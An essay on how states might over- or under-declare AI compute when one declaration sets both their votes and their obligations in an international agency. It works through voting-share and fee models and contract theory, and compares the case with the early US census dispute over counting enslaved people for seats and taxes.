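# Over-declaring and under-declaring compute when one declaration sets a state's votes and its obligations

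## What a compute declaration would decide

Compute is the processing capacity of specialised AI chips. Engineers and governments measure it in chips, operations per second or the electrical power the chips draw. In a compute declaration, a state would officially tell an international body how much compute it has. Researchers have proposed several international agencies that would collect such declarations, mostly to know who can train the most advanced AI systems and to keep that training within limits.

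Any such agency must also decide how its members vote. One possible rule gives each state votes in proportion to the compute it declares. If the agency used the same declaration to decide whom it inspects, what each member pays and what each may keep, a state would have reasons both to over-declare (report more than it knows to be true) and to under-declare (report less). Economists call these opposing incentives "countervailing incentives". The problem predates AI, and states have argued over population counts, national income, coffee exports and oil reserves when their rights, duties or both depended on those numbers.

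### Why count compute

An advanced AI system needs algorithms, large datasets and compute. Compute is the easiest of these for governments to regulate, according to *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*, a proposal to the G7 from the Centre for Future Generations. Outsiders can detect and measure compute, its supply chain is highly concentrated, and governments can physically grant or refuse access to it.

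The usual comparison is with nuclear technology. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. The dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A state would also struggle to hide the largest training runs. Belfield thinks that a leading run in 2030 could take tens of millions of top-end chips and 5 gigawatts of power, as much as the largest nuclear plants produce.

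Compute is only a stand-in for capability, though. Governments worry about what an AI system can do, and they often learn this only after the developer has trained it. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit systems by capability, but fall back on compute because nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. Compute also becomes a less accurate measure over time, since better algorithms get more from the same chips each year. Belfield concedes that his scenarios lose much of their force if larger training runs stop yielding gains, or if developers learn to spread training across many sites. Votes allocated by compute would follow the chips even in years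 when algorithms mattered more.

### What a state would report

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed. It measures compute in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100 chip from the US company NVIDIA, or 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision. An agency can use this unit to add old and new chips together in one figure, but the figure leaves out memory and other features that also affect training.

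The reporting duty covers any set of linked or co-located chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the duty applies to companies and laboratories but to almost no private owners. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would send the agency a register of these clusters, listing their locations, the type and number of chips, serial numbers where available, and how the chips are connected. The state would update the register at least every 90 days. Before moving chips, it would give 14 days' notice and wait for approval. Broken and surplus chips would still count as working until the agency had certified their destruction, so a state could not shrink its declaration by writing hardware off.

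The draft requires reports on both computing capacity and its use. Training a system takes a certain total number of operations, and a cluster's capacity determines how quickly it can complete them. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires states to report any run above 10^22 before it starts, along with the code and data. Sixteen H100s would need about a week for a run of 10^22 operations and, by the same arithmetic, about two years for one of 10^24, so the register can leave out smaller clusters.

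Under CFG's proposed Global Compute Registry, owners of large clusters would report their location and capacity, any changes of possession, and which customers they give access to and for what purpose. A national total would then be the sum of company reports, so an error could start with a company as easily as with a ministry. Belfield would add audits, in which someone other than the declaring party checks the declaration with access to facilities or records. Under his scheme, auditors of the largest data centres would receive anonymised usage reports, and inspectors might later visit to see whether the chips on site match those reports.

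### Which way each use of the number pushes

Voting weight, the share of all votes that one member holds, rewards a high declaration, and so would a council seat for the states with the most compute. A declaration also sets a state's obligations, which can be a fee, an inspection, or a limit on what it may hold or produce. Obligations generally reward a low declaration, but one common kind of limit rewards a high one.

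| What the declaration decides | Rule | Declaration that favours the state |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Vote share follows share of declared compute | High |
| Council seat | Seats go to the largest holders | High |
| Fee | Payment rises with declared compute | Low |
| Inspection | The agency visits sites above a threshold | Low |
| Fixed ceiling | No state may hold more than a set amount | Low |
| Percentage cut | Each state gives up a fraction of its recorded starting level | High |

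How much a state gains by under-declaring depends on the rule. Under a proportional fee, it saves money on every chip it leaves out. Under a threshold, it gains only if it can get below the threshold. In the draft by Scher and colleagues the threshold applies to each cluster, so a country with hundreds of data centres would gain nothing by understating its total by a few per cent. It would have to leave whole sites off the register or break them into pieces of 16 H100-equivalents or less, and the draft forbids breaking them up for that purpose. Under a fixed ceiling, a state above the limit gains by hiding the surplus, but a state well below it has no reason to hide anything. The START I treaty of 1991, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, set such a ceiling, limiting the United States and the Soviet Union to 6,000 deployed warheads each, regardless of how many they had started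 with.

A percentage cut needs a baseline, a recorded starting level from which the agency calculates later cuts or quotas. Suppose a state holds 100 units of compute and expects a cut of 20 per cent. If it declares 100, it keeps 80. If it declares 125 and nobody checks, the cut leaves it with 100, so it gives up nothing. The obligation therefore gives the state a reason to over-declare, in addition to the votes it would gain. An agency that relied on limits to discourage inflated declarations would get more of them under this rule, and would need fees, inspections or audits to hold the declared figure down. How large those would have to be can be calculated, and depends on what a vote is worth to the state.

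Timing complicates the sorting, because the same state could over-declare in the first year and under-declare in the third. A state benefits from declaring a high number only while the agency is recording the baseline. Once the cut applies, the state in the example must show that it holds no more than 100, so it has a reason to under-declare any chips it has bought in the meantime.

A low declaration may also bring a state benefits other than votes. CFG wants its agency to assess how unevenly compute is spread across regions, because a shortage can hold back research, education and jobs. If an agency then directed help to the countries with the least compute, a state with little compute would have a reason to under-declare. Other benefits depend on a state's conduct. Belfield proposes that only states whose regulation an international agency has certified should be allowed to import the most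 advanced chips. Such a rule gives states no reason to over-declare or under-declare, and a state that needs imports would risk losing them if inspectors caught it in a false declaration.

### Institutions in late 2026

No international agency has the power to demand compute declarations, inspect data centres or limit what states hold. The closest thing to a political mandate is "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, South Africa and Singapore. The leaders ask UN member states to look into founding a body that would write standards, make verification possible and convene governments once AI systems pass certain thresholds.

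The Call binds nobody and creates no agency. Its thresholds concern the capability of AI systems, and governments would still have to negotiate them. It does not commit its signatories to counting chips, although almost any kind of verification would raise the question of what to count.

A treaty-based AI organisation exists on paper. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. China's foreign ministry announced that by 9 November founding membership had grown to 38 and China had become the first to ratify (Yicai, *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺*, 2026). Russia's government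 accepted the agreement in a decree that took effect on 26 November (Klerk.ru, *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, 2026).

*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that is to promote international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI. Klerk.ru's summary, which followed the Russian foreign ministry's publication of the agreement, describes joint research and teaching projects and an exchange of experience and technology. Neither account mentions inspections or limits on compute. Neither gives a rule for votes or funding, so it is unclear how WAICO will weigh its members.

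Membership is another obstacle to building a compute agency from either initiative. No G7 or EU country was among WAICO's first 29 signatories, according to The Business Times' *Waico*, and the leaders behind the Call include none from the United States, China, Britain or France. No initiative has yet brought the United States and China, where most advanced AI development takes place, under one set of rules.

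### The numbers that current proposals use

Existing drafts for an AI agency base votes, budgets and inspections on different numbers. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty gives control to an executive council that starts with the United States and China and decides by consensus. Council members fund the agency on a scale they set themselves. Declared compute determines which sites inspectors visit but doesn't affect anyone's vote, so a government under the treaty would have a reason to under-declare its compute and no reason to over-declare it.

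Another version of the treaty, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sets up an International Superintelligence Agency with worldwide membership. Under its *Article III*, each state has one vote in the general conference. The agency also has a council of 15, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten filled by election with a geographic balance. The council makes most decisions by majority. States pay on a scale derived from the UN's budget scale, which is based largely on national income, with a floor and a ceiling. A state with few chips could therefore pay more than a state with many chips but a smaller economy.

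Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to proposing a single number that sets both votes and obligations. The research organisation describes a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Votes would follow equity, the share of the project that each member owns. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the eight other founders 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that agree to stop training leading models of their own. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale, though companies that bought some would get no vote. Founders would invest in proportion to their equity, so those with more votes would also pay more.

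In that scheme, a founder's equity sets both a right and a duty, but the founder has little room to misreport it because equity records a payment and the project knows what it has received. Compute is easier to misreport because it sits in data centres that the state controls, and an agency would at first have to rely on the state's declaration.

CFG's registry, by contrast, would collect the figures that a compute-weighted vote would need. CFG describes the institution as "co-governed by its member states" but proposes no voting weights.

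None of these proposals ties both votes and obligations to declared compute. Neither does any body in the summary table of Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal review that describes votes weighted by capital, financial contributions, economic size, use of a service, and trade. The problem of opposing incentives in compute declarations can therefore be analysed before a proposal creates it.

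There are reasons to expect an agency for AI chips to weight votes by compute. Forethought's review finds that weighted voting makes powerful states easier to recruit, and cites the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, as a body that lacked it and failed to bring in the United States. The review also explains that commodity organisations adopted weighted votes early because their tasks were narrow and exports and imports gave them an easily defined yardstick. An agency for AI chips would also have a narrow task, and H100-equivalents look like a yardstick. However, developing countries have often opposed weighted voting, and those with little compute would have good reason to do so again.

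Compute could also give a state political influence without a voting formula. Scher and colleagues expect that their two-member council may later admit other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development", and they leave the choice to negotiation. A government that wanted one of those seats would have a reason to declare a large amount of compute in the same register that subjects its data centres to inspection.

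## When a state gains by declaring too much or too little

Take an agency with four member states that hold 50, 30, 15 and 5 units of compute. The agency cannot see these holdings, so it adds up what the states declare and gives each one votes in proportion. If a state declares d units and the other three together declare D, its voting weight is

s = d / (d + D)

If the other three states declare truthfully, D is 70, and the state that holds 30 units gets 30 per cent of the votes by declaring honestly. Declaring 40 raises its share to 36.4 per cent, and declaring 20 cuts it to 22.2 per cent. Each extra unit adds slightly less than the one before, because it also raises the total by which the agency divides. Going from 30 to 40 adds 6.4 percentage points, while going from 40 to 50 adds only 5.3.

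These gains come out of the other members' shares. When the state declares 40, the largest member's share falls from 50 per cent to 45.5 per cent, although that member has not bought, sold or hidden any chips.

### Splitting a budget by the same shares

Now suppose the agency has a yearly budget of $100 million and collects it from the members in proportion to their voting weights. Each percentage point of votes then costs a state $1 million. A state's declaration depends on how much it would be willing to pay for a point. The table gives the net benefit, the value of a state's votes minus its bill, for a state that values a point at $2 million and one that values it at $0.5 million.

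| Declaration | Vote share | Bill | Net benefit at $2m a point | Net benefit at $0.5m a point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 22.2% | $22.2m | $22.2m | −$11.1m |
| 30 (true) | 30.0% | $30.0m | $30.0m | −$15.0m |
| 40 | 36.4% | $36.4m | $36.4m | −$18.2m |

At $2 million a point, the state nets $6.4 million more by declaring 40 than by telling the truth. It would gain even more by declaring 100 or 1,000, since every extra point is worth $1 million more than it costs. At $0.5 million a point, the state nets $3.9 million more by declaring 20 than by telling the truth, and it would gain the most by declaring nothing.

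Under this rule, a state's votes and its bill rise in fixed proportion, so the incentives to over-declare and under-declare never balance at an honest figure in between. If a point is worth more than its price at one declaration, it is worth more at every declaration, and the state declares as much as it can; if a point is worth less, the state declares as little as it can.

The bill can still make misreporting less tempting. Near the truth, each extra declared unit adds about 0.7 of a percentage point to a state's share of the votes and about $0.7 million to its bill. A state that values a point at $2 million would gain about $1.4 million from the first false unit without the bill, and gains half that with it. A state that values a point at $0.5 million would gain $0.35 million per unit by over-declaring without the bill, and gains the same amount by under-declaring with it. If a state values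 a point at less than $0.5 million, the bill creates a stronger incentive to under-declare than the incentive to over-declare that it removes. Tying the budget to the same declaration therefore reduces the incentive to misreport only for states that value votes at more than half their price.

If a point is worth exactly $1 million to the state, its net benefit is zero whatever it declares. James Madison hoped for a balance of this kind in 1788, when he defended a census that would set both seats and taxes. But such a state has no reason either to lie or to tell the truth, and a small change in what it wants from the agency would give it a reason to over-declare or under-declare. A small penalty for lying, such as embarrassment if discovered, would be enough to keep it honest, along with a state whose valuation is close to $1 million.

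Other members might not object to a false declaration. When the state with 30 units declares 40, the largest member loses 4.5 points and pays $4.5 million less. If it values a point at $0.5 million, it is $2.3 million better off and has no reason to object.

### Charging for each declared unit

An agency could instead charge a fixed fee, f, for every declared unit. The bill then rises in a straight line while each extra unit buys fewer votes, so a state eventually reaches a declaration beyond which more votes are not worth the fee. Let V be what all the votes together would be worth to the state. Its net benefit is

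V × d / (d + D) − f × d

One more declared unit brings votes worth VD/(d + D)² and costs f. The state stops where the two are equal, which gives its best declaration:

d = √(VD/f) − D

With V at $200 million (the same $2 million a point as before), D at 70 and a fee of $1 million, the state's best declaration is 48.3 units. It holds 30, so it over-declares by 18.3 and gains $3.4 million.

If the same state held 60 units and everything else stayed the same, its best declaration would still be 48.3, because the formula doesn't include the true holding. The state would then under-declare by 11.7 units and gain about $1 million.

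For any one state, the agency could set a fee that makes declaring truthfully the state's best choice. A state with 30 units would declare 30 if the fee were $1.4 million. But a state with 60 units, facing the same fee and the same rivals, would also declare 30. Each of the four members would also need a different fee, as the next table shows. The table assumes that every state values all the votes at $200 million, and each row assumes that the other three states declare truthfully.

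| Compute held | Fee at which the truth is best | Best declaration at a $1m fee |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $1.0m | 50.0 |
| 30 | $1.4m | 48.3 |
| 15 | $1.7m | 45.4 |
| 5 | $1.9m | 42.8 |

At a fee of $1 million, the largest state happens to declare its true holdings, while the smallest declares more than eight times what it holds. The agency could set the right fee for each member only if it already knew what that member held, which would make declarations unnecessary.

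### Why the truth drops out

Both rules are examples of a more general result. A state that declares an amount d gains G(d) in total and loses C(d), so it picks the d that maximizes G(d) − C(d). Its true holding, c, is in neither term, so two states that value votes equally and face the same rivals will declare the same number, whatever they hold. A steeper fee, a council seat for large holders or a cap on votes would change that number, but wouldn't make it depend on what the state actually holds.

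A state's true compute, c, affects which declaration, d, is best for it only if some gain or loss depends on c as well as on d. A penalty for a gap that an audit finds between the two would be one such loss.

Even then the declaration need not be honest. In the earlier example of a 20 per cent cut from a declared baseline, a state with 100 units declared 125 and kept all its chips. With a small fee per declared unit and no votes at stake, it would have no reason to declare more, because it cannot keep more chips than it has. A state with 60 units would likewise declare 75. Every declaration would be 25 per cent above the true holding, so the agency could recover the true figures by dividing by 1.25. But if it based the cuts on the corrected figures, the state with 100 units would declare 156 next time.

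### When all four states misreport

So far we have assumed that three of the four states declare honestly, which is hard to justify because they have the same incentives as the fourth. Suppose instead that each state adjusts its declaration to the others' until none can gain by changing. If the fee is still $1 million and every state values all the votes at $200 million, all four declare 37.5 units and hold 25 per cent of the votes each. Because the declarations are identical, they don't show who holds 50 units and who holds 5.

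Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. Rivals in such a contest spend money to win shares of a prize. Total fees rise from $100 million to $150 million, while the number of votes stays the same. Each state ends up with a net benefit of $12.5 million. Under honest declarations the four would have had $50 million, $30 million, $15 million and $5 million, so only the smallest gains. Under the shared budget, if all four valued a percentage point above its price, they would keep answering higher declarations with still higher ones, without end.

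If the states value votes differently, those that value them more declare more compute. For example, if the state with 5 units values all the votes at $300 million and the others still value them at $200 million, that state declares 74.4 units and the others declare 29.8 each. The state with the least compute then has 45 per cent of the votes.

The agency cannot observe these valuations, and a government may not know its own until a particular decision comes up. It could want votes badly in a year when the agency sets limits on training and hardly at all in a year when the agency writes reporting forms. So even an outsider who knew a state's exact holdings could not predict from this model whether it would over-declare or under-declare.

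The model also treats every percentage point as equally valuable, which is unrealistic if the agency decides by simple majority. With honest declarations, the largest of the four states has exactly half the votes, so it can block any decision but needs one partner to pass one. If the state with 30 units declares 29, the largest state has 50 votes out of 99 and can decide everything alone. If it declares 31, the three smaller states have 51 votes out of 101 and can outvote the largest. Any declaration from 31 to 39 gives the same possible majorities. At 41 the state could form a majority with the 15-unit state alone, and at 71 it would need no partner. The gains from over-declaring therefore come in steps, and the first requires over-declaring by only one unit, which could pass for a counting error.

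### What economists have proved about opposing incentives

Economists have studied opposing incentives mainly in contracts between a "principal", such as a regulator, and an "agent", such as a firm, whose private information is called its type. In most of these models, every agent wants to lie in the same direction. Lewis and Sappington (1989), in *Countervailing incentives in agency problems*, analysed a regulated firm that might want to lie in either direction. The firm knows its marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit) and its fixed cost. The regulator knows neither, but knows that firms with a lower marginal cost have a higher fixed cost.

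An example with two possible firms shows how this can lead both to report their costs truthfully. One firm has a marginal cost of $10 and the other $12, and the $10 firm's fixed cost is $90 higher. The regulator sets the price at the marginal cost the firm reports and reimburses the fixed cost that goes with it. Customers buy 50 units at $10 and 40 at $12.

If the low-cost firm claims to be the high-cost one, it earns an extra $2 on each of 40 units, or $80, but gives up $90 of reimbursement. If the high-cost firm claims to be the low-cost one, it collects an extra $90 but loses $2 on each of 50 units, or $100. Either lie costs the firm $10, so both firms tell the truth.

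This balance is more robust than the exact offset in the compute example. It holds whenever the gap in fixed costs is between $80 and $100, and inside that range honesty is strictly better than lying. This is because each firm must still produce at its real cost after making its claim, so the same false claim is worth different amounts to different firms. Outside that range, one of the firms gains by lying. With a gap of $60, the low-cost firm gains $20 by exaggerating its marginal cost, and with a gap of $120, the high-cost firm gains $20 by understating its own.

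In *Countervailing Incentives in Adverse Selection Models*, Aguirre and Beitia (2014) define an agent as having opposing incentives when whether it would overstate or understate its type depends on what that type is. They prove that this happens exactly when, under the terms a fully informed principal would set, there is some type in the middle of the range at which a slightly higher or lower type would not change the agent's payoff. Agents on one side of that point want to overstate their type, and agents on the other side want to understate it.

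The fee per unit meets this definition. In the earlier example, a state that holds less than 48.3 units over-declares and a state that holds more under-declares. The shared budget does not meet it, because a state's true holding does not affect which way it wants to lie.

In this theory, agents tell the truth because the principal designs the contract so that they gain nothing by lying. To do this, the principal has to leave some agents with more than they would need to take part, a surplus that economists call an informational rent. To reduce these rents, the principal moves the terms away from the efficient ones, and when agents have opposing incentives, it moves them up for some types and down for others. In the case that Lewis and Sappington studied, the two adjustments meet at intermediate types, and a whole range of types gets identical terms, which economists call pooling. The principal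 can then no longer tell these agents apart by the terms they accept.

Maggi and Rodriguez-Clare (1995) found in *On Countervailing Incentives* that whether the optimal contract pools types depends on how an agent's payoff varies with its type. If the payoff rises and then falls, so that middle types do best, the contract gives every type its own terms. It may pool some types if the payoff falls and then rises, so that middle types do worst. The firm in Lewis and Sappington's model fits this second pattern. Aguirre and Beitia explain that a single middle type earns no profit and that the regulator pools the types around it.

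Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, considered agents whose alternatives to the contract depend on their type. States would probably differ in this way too, since one with a lot of compute can achieve more outside an agency than one with little. Jullien showed that the rent then need not rise or fall steadily across the range of types. Types in the middle may earn no rent, or the principal may exclude them. In an agency, states with a medium amount of compute could therefore gain nothing from membership or never join.

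A principal may create opposing incentives on purpose. In a companion article, *Inflexible Rules in Incentive Problems* (1989), Lewis and Sappington argued that this can explain why so many contracts use standard terms with few exceptions. The principal gives the agent an important factor of production at the outset, so the agent also has a reason to lie in the opposite direction, and the best contract then offers many types of agent the same terms. An agency that copied this idea might give every state in a broad middle band the same votes and the same fee. States well inside the band would gain nothing from small misreports, but states near its edges would still benefit from them.

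### Why these results do not carry over directly

In all these models the principal writes the contract. Aguirre and Beitia's principal, for example, sets both what the agent does and what it receives. The members of an international agency, however, would negotiate its rules, and each would already know how much compute it had. A state that planned to over-declare could press for a low fee before any state had declared its compute.

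The theory also relies on real costs that differ between types. In the compute example, votes and fees depend only on the declaration, so no fee can reproduce the regulator's result. An agency would come closer to that result if it collected its dues in computing time. If dues were a tenth of declared compute, a state with 30 units that declared 300 would have to hand over all 30.

Lewis and Sappington's firm also has only one secret, because the regulator knows how the firm's fixed cost depends on its marginal cost. A state has at least two secrets, its holdings and the value it puts on votes, and neither reveals the other. Aguirre and Beitia point to research on agents with several pieces of private information, but leave a general theorem for such cases to future work.

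Outside information would help an agency, though perhaps less than expected. Danau and Vinella (2017), in *Contractual design in agency problems with non-monotonic cost and correlated information*, let the principal see a public signal related to the agent's type after the contract has been carried out. An independent estimate of a state's chips would be such a signal. The principal can reward or punish the agent according to the signal, but the loss it may impose is limited. Under some technical conditions, the principal can always get the best possible outcome if the agent's total cost falls and then rises with its type. If the cost rises and then falls, as in Lewis and Sappington's model, the principal can do so only when the slopes are not too steep. Opposing incentives can then make honest reporting harder to secure than if every agent wanted to lie in the same direction.

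The most useful extension for compute may be the case where an agent can lie in only one direction. Krähmer and Strausz (2024), in *Unidirectional Incentive Compatibility*, give the example of a taxpayer: if she exaggerates her wealth, the authorities can expose her by asking to see her accounts. They found that when agents have opposing incentives, the principal always does strictly better if agents cannot lie in both directions. The principal can then pay an honest agent well without worrying that agents of other types will copy it, because those who would want to cannot.

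Compute may have the same asymmetry, because a state can show an inspector the chips it declares but cannot easily prove that it has no others. Suppose the four states could declare only chips that they could show. At a fee of $1 million, with every state valuing all the votes at $200 million, the three smaller states would declare what they hold because they could not over-declare as they would like. The largest already does best by declaring the 50 units it holds. All four declarations would then be true, but the largest state's would stay true only while it valued the votes enough. If it valued all the votes at $100 million, it would declare 20.7 units and hide the rest.

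## Population counts for seats and taxes in the early United States

In 1788, James Madison claimed that the new Constitution gave the states good reason to count their populations honestly, because it would use one census to divide both seats in Congress and certain taxes. American politicians had by then argued for more than ten years over how to count the states' populations. The hardest question was how to count enslaved people, and many delegates gave one answer when the count set taxes and the opposite when it set seats.

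Enslaved people had no part in the decision and could not vote, whichever rule won. The delegates were deciding how much each enslaved person would add to the tax bill, and later to the power, of the state that held them in slavery.

### Counting for taxes, 1776 to 1783

In July 1776 the Continental Congress debated a draft of the Articles of Confederation, the first common constitution of the thirteen colonies. The draft gave each colony one vote and divided common expenses among the colonies by number of inhabitants. A higher count would therefore raise a colony's share of the expenses without giving it more votes.

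According to Thomas Jefferson's notes of the debate, reprinted in University of Chicago Press' *Article 1, Section 2, Clause 3*, Samuel Chase of Maryland wanted to count only white inhabitants. He argued that enslaved people were property, and that southern farmers put their savings into buying them as northern farmers put theirs into cattle. John Adams of Massachusetts replied that 500 free labourers produced no more surplus to tax than 500 enslaved ones, so the count should include everyone. Benjamin Harrison of Virginia proposed a compromise that counted two enslaved people as one free person. Chase's amendment failed, with seven northern colonies against it, five colonies from Delaware southwards for it, and Georgia's delegates split.

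The final Articles avoided the question by dividing expenses according to the value of each state's land and buildings. A state therefore gained by under-declaring its land and had no reason to over-declare it. In February 1783 Congress had still not settled how to value the land, and it debated how long a first valuation should last. According to Madison's notes in *Elliot's Debates, Volume 5*, the New England states generally wanted an expiry date, because they expected the war-damaged South to get too low a figure. The southern states expected a favourable valuation and wanted it to stand until Congress revoked it, which would take seven votes.

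A committee proposed in March 1783 to go back to counting people. As Elliot records, four New England delegates said that four enslaved people should count as three free ones. Daniel Carroll of Maryland wanted four to count as one. John Rutledge of South Carolina would accept counting two as one but thought three as one fairer. Madison then suggested counting five as three, the three-fifths ratio. Congress struck it out the same day and restored it on 1 April by a vote of eight states to one. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Amendment to Share Expenses According to Population* (2024) quotes Madison explaining that members had changed their votes partly from "despair on both sides of a more favorable rate". The ratio was a bargain between two groups of taxpayers. Eleven states ratified the amendment, but the Articles required all thirteen, so it never took effect.

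### Counting for seats in 1787

The Constitutional Convention of 1787 planned a House of Representatives in which larger states would have more seats, so a higher count would now give a state more power. Madison's notes, excerpted in Teaching American History's *The Three-Fifths Clause Revisited*, show the South Carolina delegates Pierce Butler and Charles Cotesworth Pinckney insisting that enslaved people be counted in full. Butler argued that an enslaved worker in his state produced as much as a free worker in Massachusetts. Adams had used almost the same argument in 1776 to raise the South's taxes.

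| Year | What the count would set | Share of enslaved people to count, according to southern delegates | According to northern delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1776 | Taxes | Chase: none; Harrison: a half | Adams: all |
| 1783 | Taxes | Carroll: a quarter; Rutledge: a third, or a half as a compromise | Four New Englanders: three-quarters |
| 1787 | Seats | Butler and Pinckney: all | Gerry: three-fifths at most; Gouverneur Morris: none |

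The delegates themselves noticed the reversal. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts complained that southerners who had called enslaved people inferior workers in the tax debate now called them equal to free workers. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina answered that New Englanders had argued for equality in that debate.

Not everyone switched. Williamson and Gorham supported three-fifths for seats, as they had come to do for taxes. Butler's motion to count enslaved people in full lost by seven states to three, and Virginia and North Carolina voted against it although it would have brought them more seats. Self-interest explains the two extremes better than the votes in the middle.

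These delegates disagreed about how much each person should count. A state can gain as much from a favourable weighting as from a false report, so none of them had to falsify a number. An agency that totals different chips in H100-equivalents would have to settle a similar question about its conversion rates.

On 12 July Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania moved that taxation should follow representation, then limited his proposal to direct taxes, those that Congress would divide among the states. William Davie declared that North Carolina would never join a union that counted enslaved people at less than three-fifths. James Wilson of Pennsylvania thought the ratio would cause less offence if it was applied to taxes first and seats were then based on taxes. The combined rule passed by six states to two, with two divided.

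The link between seats and taxes thus helped delegates accept a ratio that many of them disliked. Twelve days later Morris hoped to remove the link, which he had meant only "as a bridge to assist us over a gulf", but it stayed in the Constitution. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Springer v. United States* quotes his words from the convention's records.

The rule also rewarded states for enslaving more people. John Dickinson of Delaware, in a note of July 1787 published in ConSource's *Acting before the World*, objected that every importation of enslaved people would increase a state's power over the others. *Debates on Slavery (1787)* records that Luther Martin of Maryland made the same complaint in August, when he proposed to let Congress tax or prohibit the slave trade. A tax share that grew with the count could discourage this, but only if Congress collected the tax.

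### Madison's case for one count

The argument about honest counting comes from *The Federalist 54*, probably by Madison, which appeared in a New York newspaper on 12 February 1788 under the name "Publius". It was one of the Federalist essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution. *The Federalist 54* mostly defends the three-fifths ratio, in the voice of a southern advocate. One objection it considers is that states should not gain seats by counting enslaved people, who do not vote there. The advocate replies that each state decides which of its inhabitants may vote. The author admits that the advocate's reasoning is "a little strained in some points" but accepts the ratio.

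The last paragraph says that the accuracy of the census would depend considerably on the attitude of the states, and perhaps on their help. States would want to exaggerate a count that set only their seats and reduce one that set only their taxes. With one count for both, "the States will have opposite interests, which will controul and ballance each other". This is the earliest known full statement of the idea that opposing incentives can produce an honest declaration.

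Publius did not estimate how strong either interest would be. A state with one more percentage point of the counted population would get about one more point of the seats in the House and owe about one more point of any direct tax. Under this shared-budget rule, even an exact offset would only leave a state indifferent between the truth and a lie. The two interests would come close to offsetting each other only if the taxes were large and frequent enough to match the value of the seats.

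In June 1787 Dickinson had proposed to the convention another way to connect votes with payments. Each state would be represented according to what it actually contributed, so that it would have an interest in doing its duty. As with paid-in equity in Forethought's proposed AGI project, states would have had little to misreport. In the debate printed in Teaching American History's *The Three-Fifths Clause*, Rufus King of Massachusetts objected that import duties would probably supply part of the revenue, so Connecticut and New Jersey, which imported little, might end up with no representation.

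### Eight censuses and few direct taxes

Madison had reason to expect the taxes to matter. According to Johnson, in *Apportionment of Direct Taxes*, the founders expected Congress to use direct taxes and understood the term to cover nearly everything except customs duties. Congress passed acts imposing them in 1798, 1813, 1815, 1816 and 1861, according to the list in *Springer*. The 1815 tax, set at $6 million a year by *An Act to provide additional revenues for defraying the expenses of government*, was the first meant to recur, but Congress replaced it with a smaller one in 1816 and then imposed no direct tax until 1861.

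Wiki Law School's *Constitution of the United States/Art. I/Sec. 9/Clause 4 Direct Taxes* illustrates the rule with the tax of 1861. Congress fixed the total at $20 million and divided it among the states by population, so a state owed $200,000 for each percentage point of the count. Maryland's share was $436,823, and the state paid $371,300 after a discount for paying the tax itself, according to the Maryland State Archives. Congress later returned the money through an act, quoted in *Sams v. United States*, that credited the states with everything collected and cancelled what they still owed.

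Seats, by contrast, were based on every census. The United States took eight censuses between 1790 and 1860, and each set the states' seats for about ten years. Judging by the dates of the direct taxes, the censuses of 1800, 1820, 1830, 1840 and 1850 were never used to divide a direct tax among the states.

Congress had a practical reason to avoid direct taxes. Population was a poor measure of what a state could pay, as Publius conceded. In a 1790s case about a federal tax on carriages, Justice Samuel Chase imagined two states with equal populations, one with 100 carriages and the other with 1,000. If each state had to raise the same sum, owners in the first would pay ten times as much per carriage as owners in the second. The Supreme Court ruled that the carriage tax was not a direct tax, so Congress did not have to divide it by population. It ruled the same way on an income tax in *Springer*.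 More and more of the government's revenue could therefore come from taxes that did not depend on the population count.

Before 1787 the states escaped their obligations more simply, by not paying. In 1783 there had been fierce arguments over how much each state should pay, but most states soon ignored what they owed. The Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 71* reports that Congress asked the states for $3.8 million in 1786 and received $663.

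An obligation that is rarely imposed cannot balance votes that count every year. In the four-state compute example, a state with 30 units did best by declaring 48.3 when the agency charged $1 million a year for each declared unit. If the agency collected that fee in only one year out of ten, while the votes still counted every year, the average fee would fall to $100,000 and the state's best declaration would rise to 304 units. An agency could end up in this position unintentionally. If members found declared compute an unfair basis for fees, they might pay for the agency in some other way but still base votes on declared compute.

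### Who took the census

Because the taxes were so rare, states had good reason to want a high count, but they did not control the counting. At the convention, Edmund Randolph of Virginia had argued that the national legislature should direct the census because the states would have too much of a stake in the result to count impartially. Congress gave the work to federal marshals and their assistants, who carried out every census from 1790 to 1870, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Marshals*.

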